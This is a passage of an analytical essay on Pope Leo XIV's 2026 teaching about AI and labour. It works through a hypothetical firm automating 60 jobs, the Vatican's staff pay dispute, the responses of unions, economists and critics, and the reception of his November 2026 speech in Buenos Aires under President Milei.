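Under paragraphs 152 and 156, the company has to weigh what happens to the 60 people as well as the saving. Dismissing them and keeping the whole $1.8 million would fail that test. Retraining seems the least it could do, and it has to lead to work. A $10,000 course for a job that AI is also taking over would not help them. The company should also ask whether it needs to cut 60 jobs at all, or whether it could use the system to help its existing staff or shrink more slowly as people leave.

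None of this decides who should get the remaining $1.2 million. It could go entirely to any one of these uses:

| Use of the $1.2 million | What it would buy |
|---|---|
| Payments to the 60 displaced workers | $20,000 each, or six months' pay |
| Bonuses for the 40 who stay | $30,000 each |
| Keeping some of the 60 in other roles | 30 people at their old salary for a year |
| Profit for the owners | $1.2 million |

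Under the just-wage principle, if $40,000 does not support a family where the centre is, the 40 workers who stay have a claim in justice to a pay rise, which ranks above any bonus or dividend. Much of the rest depends on how long the displaced workers go without a job. If all of them are out of work for six months, they lose $1.2 million between them, exactly the sum that is left. If it takes them a year to find work, they lose $2.4 million, which the company could not cover even with its entire first-year saving.

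In the second year, the company has no retraining bill, so its saving goes back up to $1.8 million, and the 60 workers are no longer employed there. Leo XIV gives no formula for dividing that money or for deciding how long the company owes the workers anything. Subsidiarity suggests that the company and its workers should negotiate the split, preferably before the company signs the contract for the AI, with the law setting a minimum. Two fair-minded companies could follow this procedure and arrive at very different sums.

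### Catholic legislators, August 2026

In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, delivered on 21 August 2026, Leo XIV (2026) told members of the International Catholic Legislators Network that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He said that good laws protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy and require transparency. He repeated the encyclical's call, in paragraph 106, for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight, and added that oversight can be local, national or international.

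Leo XIV mentioned workers in one clause, where he described a "subtle form of domination" that includes cases where "the dignity of workers is subordinated to the optimization of systems". He also warned against economic models that make family life precarious, which is close to Pius XI's concern with a family's needs, but the policies he recommended were support for marriage, parents and the young. He did not mention a minimum wage, a retraining fund or a right to consultation, so a legislator who wanted to help the 60 people in the support centre would have had a moral criterion but no specific labour measure to propose. He added that poorer nations could become dependent on richer ones for AI, and that innovation could become a vehicle for "economic colonialism".

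Christopher Hale, who writes the newsletter Letters from Leo, says in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) that popes often emphasize different parts of a long encyclical over the following months. That seems the right way to read the speech. It is consistent with Leo XIV's view that the church has no technical answers to offer, although a retraining fund is not really a technical matter.

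### The Vatican as an employer

The pope is also an employer, and in autumn 2026 his staff had a grievance over pay, unrelated to AI. In 2021 Francis had reduced some Vatican salaries and suspended, for part of the staff, the rises that come with every two years of service. Leo XIV repealed these measures on 14 September 2026, with effect from the start of that month, but employees did not get back the rises they had missed. According to InfoVaticana's *León XIV recibe a los empleados del Vaticano tras sus reclamaciones salariales* (2026), the Association of Vatican Lay Employees asked for a one-off payment or other compensation, and for a review of the effect on pensions. It also complained that nobody had consulted the workers.

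On 5 October, Leo XIV received the Association of Vatican Lay Employees and a group that represents women in the Vatican. His address, *Delegazione dell'Associazione Dipendenti Laici Vaticani; e dell'Associazione Donne in Vaticano* (Leo XIV, 2026), began with the challenges that AI poses to work and quoted paragraphs 148 and 149 of his encyclical. He urged both groups to pursue dialogue and hoped for a workplace where people are not used or passed over, but he did not mention pay. He also quoted a 1982 letter in which John Paul II wrote that it does not accord with the church's social doctrine for associations of this kind to slide into conflict or struggle.

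Nothing in the dispute, including the missed rise, shows that the Vatican pays less than a just wage. That would depend on what the employees earn and what their families need. The complaint about consultation is stronger, because Catholic teaching asks other employers to consult their workers. Leo XIV's emphasis on dialogue partly answers it, but dialogue helps the weaker side most when that side has some other recourse. John Paul II accepted in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that workers may strike under the right conditions. In his 1982 letter, he asked Vatican staff to forgo that pressure because they belong to a community with a shared religious mission. Such a community would seem to owe its workers more consultation than an ordinary company does, since they have given up more of their power to insist on it.

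Later that month Leo XIV changed the staff rules of the Roman Curia, the church's central administration. InfoVaticana's *León XIV cambia las reglas para sancionar y despedir a empleados* (2026) reports new disciplinary procedures and wider rights of defence for employees who face longer suspensions. These protect individuals accused of misconduct but do not address the lost rises or the say over pay that the association had requested.

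## How unions, employers and economists read the argument

Leo XIV tells firms, unions and states what they owe workers but recommends few specific measures, so people with very different programmes have agreed with him. Some engage with his argument, while others mostly cite him in support of causes they already held. The second group's agreement is weak evidence of what he meant, whether or not their causes are right.

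### Unions and bishops

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, welcomed the encyclical soon after its release. Its president, Liz Shuler, called AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" if people fail to harness it properly, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo’s denunciation of AI’s danger* (2026). She spoke of workplaces where workers had lost their jobs, their health and even their lives because of the reckless use of AI. She highlighted the encyclical's principles of responsible planning, assessment of human and social impact, and inclusion of the most vulnerable, and said that unions had called for the same principles.

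Shuler's reading has a basis in Leo XIV's text. Planning and assessment have to happen before a company installs a system, which is also when a union has the most power to bargain over it. But she wants more than an assessment. A company could find that a system would harm its staff and install it anyway. The three safeguards she quotes do not give workers a say in that decision, so her case for giving them a say rests more on the church's long defence of unions, which Leo XIV continues in paragraph 155.

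People's World, a left-wing newspaper, stretches the encyclical further by linking it to some 2,100 technology workers at the University of California who had applied for union recognition. The newspaper notes that the pope warned about some of the same things they complain of, but they applied before the encyclical came out, so it cannot have prompted their application. The newspaper also writes that Leo XIV "enlisted" Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who spoke at the presentation in May, and that other technology leaders in the audience stayed silent. Olah praised the Vatican's role as an informed critic, but that does not commit Anthropic to anything on jobs or pay, and the other leaders' silence at a ceremony is weak evidence of opposition.

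Timothy Noah's essay in The New Republic on 27 May had a headline about the pope's "vital message about work". Noah published a book on American income inequality in 2012, so he too came to the encyclical with a related concern.

The American bishops used gentler language than Shuler, who had spoken of corporate greed. Christian (2026) reports in *Labor Day a call to build communion, equity amid challenges of AI* that Archbishop Shelton Fabre, in the bishops' Labor Day statement, stressed Leo XIV's call to be "builders of communion" while protecting human dignity from the dangers of AI. Both the bishops and Shuler can appeal to Leo XIII, who denied that the classes are natural enemies but also defended workers' right to organise. Leo XIV's own position seems to lie between theirs. On 12 September 2026 he told employers, unions and international bodies that social dialogue means more than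 avoiding conflict, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV reclama ante empresarios, sindicatos y organismos internacionales un desarrollo* (2026). He acknowledged that their interests can be opposed, but said they have to keep talking even then.

### Alternatives to the large AI firms

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who has long promoted cooperatives, is more interested in who owns the technology. In *AI Is the New Gilded Age. Pope Leo Has a Plan*, an opinion piece for the Christian magazine Sojourners, Schneider (2026) connects the encyclical with new alternatives to the big AI firms. The Gilded Age was the period of fast industrial growth and huge private fortunes in the late nineteenth-century United States.

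Cooperative ownership is a different remedy from Shuler's. A union bargains with the owner over the gains from automation, whereas in a cooperative the workers or users are the owners and already hold those gains. Cooperatives fit both Leo XIII's wish to spread ownership and Leo XIV's extension of the universal destination of goods to algorithms, so the encyclical supports them. But "plan" is too strong a word, because Leo XIV does not prefer cooperatives to other ways of sharing the gains.

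Training a leading AI model costs far more than most groups of workers could ever save, but a defender of cooperatives can answer that they do not need to build the models. Translators, for example, could jointly own an agency, run a freely available model on rented computers and share whatever time or money it saved them. Catholics have a precedent in Mondragon, the group of industrial cooperatives that a priest helped to start in the Basque Country in the 1950s. The argument for cooperatives is strongest while good models are free or cheap. If an agency depended on one large supplier, that supplier could raise its prices and take much of the gain.

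### The economic case against protecting jobs

Paragraph 152 of the encyclical is the part most open to objection from economists. In that paragraph, Leo XIV welcomes technology that frees people from heavy, repetitive or dangerous work, but insists that the general rule must still be to protect jobs and the irreplaceable role of the person. He writes that the pursuit of higher profits cannot justify decisions that systematically sacrifice employment. *Homilia TEDEUM 25 de mayo 2026* (2026), a homily preached in Argentina on the country's national day, quoted the paragraph at length on the day the encyclical came out.

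Economists who favour free markets have a serious objection to any such rule. Living standards rise largely because the same work needs fewer people over time. If governments had protected handloom weavers' jobs, cloth would have stayed expensive, and the poor would have suffered most because they spent a larger share of their income on clothing. Protection can also favour people who have jobs over people who want them, because firms that cannot easily dismiss workers are slower to hire. This is especially awkward for Leo XIV, because a strict rule against cutting jobs could make it even harder for young people to enter occupations exposed to AI.

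Leo XIV's wording leaves room for an answer. A general rule allows exceptions, he names some himself, and "systematically" suggests that he objects to a pattern of decisions rather than to every automated task. On this reading, a firm that wants to cut jobs must show that it has good reasons and has considered the alternatives. The rule could cover openings for new workers as well as existing jobs. This reading makes the rule easier to defend economically, but it protects fewer people, because a firm under pressure from competitors can usually produce a good reason.

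A second objection is that displaced workers do have a claim, but should be compensated with money instead of keeping their jobs. In the hypothetical support centre, the saving of $1.8 million a year comes to $30,000 for each displaced worker. The company could pay each of them $30,000 a year to stay at home and be no worse off than if it had kept them all at $40,000. Anyone who could earn more than $10,000 a year elsewhere, or who valued the free time at more than that, would prefer the payment. Keeping the jobs would then waste money that could have made both sides better off.

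Leo XIV answers that work gives people more than income. That answer is weaker here than against ordinary unemployment, because a job that survives only because a rule forbids cutting it is little evidence that other people need the work. His better reply is probably the practical one that nothing in the calculation makes the company pay the $30,000. In most cases it will not pay unless a law or a union contract requires it. An economist who defends automation because the winners could compensate the losers has not shown that they will.

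The most fundamental objection is to the idea that market outcomes can be unjust. Adam Smith used "invisible hand" to describe how people who seek their own gain can serve others without intending to. Friedrich Hayek built on that tradition in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), arguing that justice applies to what people do and not to a distribution of income that nobody designed. If wages fall because millions of customers prefer a cheaper service, there may be no one who has wronged the workers, and calling the result unjust would misuse the word.

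Hayek's argument is a reason not to treat the gap between rich and poor as an injustice in itself, but it is a weaker objection to the duties Leo XIV assigns to firms. A manager's decision to replace 60 people is a deliberate act, so it can be judged by Hayek's own standard. The manager may answer that a rival would otherwise take the business. That is sometimes true, and a firm that keeps its workers may close later. For that reason Leo XIV also addresses states and international bodies, since under a rule that binds all competitors, a firm would not lose business to them for treating its workers decently. Whether such a rule would be worth the higher prices is an economic question, and he gives no estimate.

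### Too mild

Matthew Walther, a Catholic writer and critic of AI, made the opposite criticism. In The New York Times on 26 May he called the encyclical "disappointingly measured and cautious". His complaint has some force when it comes to work. If Leo XIV thinks that AI may have greater consequences than the industrial revolution, and that money cannot make up for the loss of a job, he might be expected to ask for more than impact assessments and retraining. Governments could at least write Leo XIII's demands on working hours and child labour into law.

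The case for the pope's caution is that employment studies do not yet show a general loss of jobs to AI, so a call to halt or ban the technology on behalf of workers would have to rely on a forecast. If he committed the church to a detailed programme, it could also be out of date within a few years. This seems a good defence of his refusal to oppose AI outright, but a weaker one of his silence on measures that would help under almost any forecast, such as a legal right for workers to be notified and consulted before their employer automates their jobs.

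### The speech in Buenos Aires

In November 2026 Leo XIV took the argument to Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, rejects much of its vocabulary. Milei, a libertarian economist, took office in December 2023 and has cut public spending and removed regulations. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that social justice is unjust because the state pays for it with taxes collected by force.

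Argentina also lost 386,200 salaried jobs between November 2023 and August 2026, according to Argentine social security figures in *León XIV, en la Argentina* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación. Of these, 183,400 went after June 2025, and the average monthly loss rose from about 10,700 before then to 13,100. The country lost 13,600 jobs in August 2026 alone, including 5,400 in the public sector. The report does not attribute any of these losses to AI, and those in the public sector are more obviously explained by the government's aim of shrinking the state.

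On 9 November, Leo XIV addressed about a thousand workers, employers, trade unionists, academics and members of popular movements at the Pontifical Catholic University of Argentina. He began with John Paul II's idea that people share in God's creation through their work, and concluded from it that work "is not an instrument of conflict" but helps to build society (Leo XIV, 2026, *Viaggio Apostolico in Argentina*). He then criticised an economy in which a few people dominate and employers value workers only for their efficiency.

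Leo's strongest words were about unemployment. *El papa León XIV ante el mundo del trabajo* (El Litoral, 2026) reports him saying that depriving someone of work gravely wounds their dignity and plunges them into social exclusion. In *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA*, Lejtman (2026) quotes his demand that access to work for everyone remain a priority of public policy. He had also emphasized exclusion in his October 2025 address, but now he gave governments a clear task.

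He warned that AI and unregulated automation could endanger "so many jobs" and that public authorities must prevent this. He said that technology must always be subordinate to ethics, and that an algorithm cannot replace human judgement or the value of a worker's presence and effort. Only the explicit mention of regulation goes beyond the encyclical.

Leo addressed each group in the hall. According to Kathpress' *Papst an Gewerkschafter und Unternehmer*, the fullest press account, he acknowledged that business owners who create jobs often risk their own fortunes, and he warned them against greed. He offered as a model Enrique Shaw, an Argentine Catholic businessman who died in 1962 and whom the church may beatify. He asked unions to do more for decent conditions and to speak for people in insecure work. El Ágora Digital's *El Papa reivindicó la justicia social y complicó la maniobra de LLA*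 (2026) reports that he called unions "an indispensable institution". He praised waste-pickers, small farmers and craftspeople for organising themselves instead of waiting for the state.

Leo's position on property and the state was more balanced than many headlines suggested. Kathpress reports that he defended private property but tied it to a duty to remove structural inequalities and consider future generations. He said governments must pursue stable policies, full employment and social inclusion. He also invoked subsidiarity, saying the state does not have to do everything itself but should keep its power to regulate for the common good.

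### How Argentines read it

The audience gave him a standing ovation. Lejtman describes a mood of harmony in the hall, where the crowd had sung a well-known folk song. The unions, employers and movements present had probably each heard something they liked, but the applause is not evidence that they agreed on wages or dismissals.

The argument outside the hall was about President Milei. It had started the day before, when Leo XIV told an audience that included Milei that the economy must serve the person and not the person the economy. Correo's *Papa León XIV ante Milei en la Casa Rosada* (2026) described that speech as markedly political. Obarrio's *El Papa habló de economía, salarios y jubilados ante Milei* (2026) reports that people close to the president called it even-handed and "very good" despite underlying differences. Leo XIV then repeated the sentence at the university, to loud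 applause.

Several news outlets read the second speech as a rebuke. Diario Junio's *En la UCA, León XIV reivindicó la justicia social* (2026) contrasted the speech's principles with much of Milei's economic policy. El Litoral called the line about public authorities a clear message to the government. El Ágora Digital claimed that the speech had spoiled an attempt by Milei's party to appropriate the pope's message. Moreno's *El Papa habló del “drama” del desempleo, reivindicó la justicia social* (2026), in the Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación, emphasised the pope's support for unions and social movements and the value he placed on state involvement. *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026), in the Peruvian business daily Gestión, led instead with the danger of unregulated AI to jobs.

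The Argentine government denied that Leo XIV had meant Milei. Officials told Rossi (2026), in *El Gobierno toma nota de los mensajes del Papa*, that the pope had been "faithful to the Gospel" and that only a petty interpretation would turn his words into a reprimand. They also told Obarrio (2026), in *El Gobierno lamenta que "todos interpretan que el Papa le habla"*, that the message was for everyone, but conceded that it affected libertarian rhetoric.

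The officials had a point about the origin of the message. Leo XIV described the sentence about the economy and the person as central to Catholic social teaching since Leo XIII, and he had made similar points a year earlier. In a November 2025 message to Argentina's main manufacturing association, he recalled workers' right to a just wage and to form unions, OSV News reported. *Leone XIV agli industriali*, an article in the conservative Italian Catholic outlet La Nuova BQ, took that message to mean that the common good is a task for everyone, not only the state. A libertarian could approve of that reading, and of the pope's defence of property and praise for people who do not wait for the state.

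Milei, who thinks social justice is unjust, cannot easily accept a speech that treats land, housing and work as requirements of social justice, whoever Leo XIV had in mind. Their disagreement is most concrete on AI. Milei courted American technology companies in 2024 by promising light regulation, while Leo XIV asked the authorities to prevent the harm that unregulated automation could do to employment. Reporters who focused on the sentence about the economy, which almost any politician could endorse, mostly did not mention this conflict.

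Opponents of Milei also claimed too much if they took the speech as support for a larger state in general. Leo XIV wanted a state that regulates, promotes employment and leaves a good deal to others, and he did not say how much it should spend or whether Argentina's cuts had gone too far. He later confirmed that part of his message was for the president personally. El Ágora Digital's *León XIV le pidió a Milei que atienda "a los más necesitados"* (2026) reports him saying that he had asked Milei, when they met, to attend to the neediest people in society. That makes it harder to argue that Milei was only one listener among many, but a request to look after the poor does not amount to a judgement on his labour policy.
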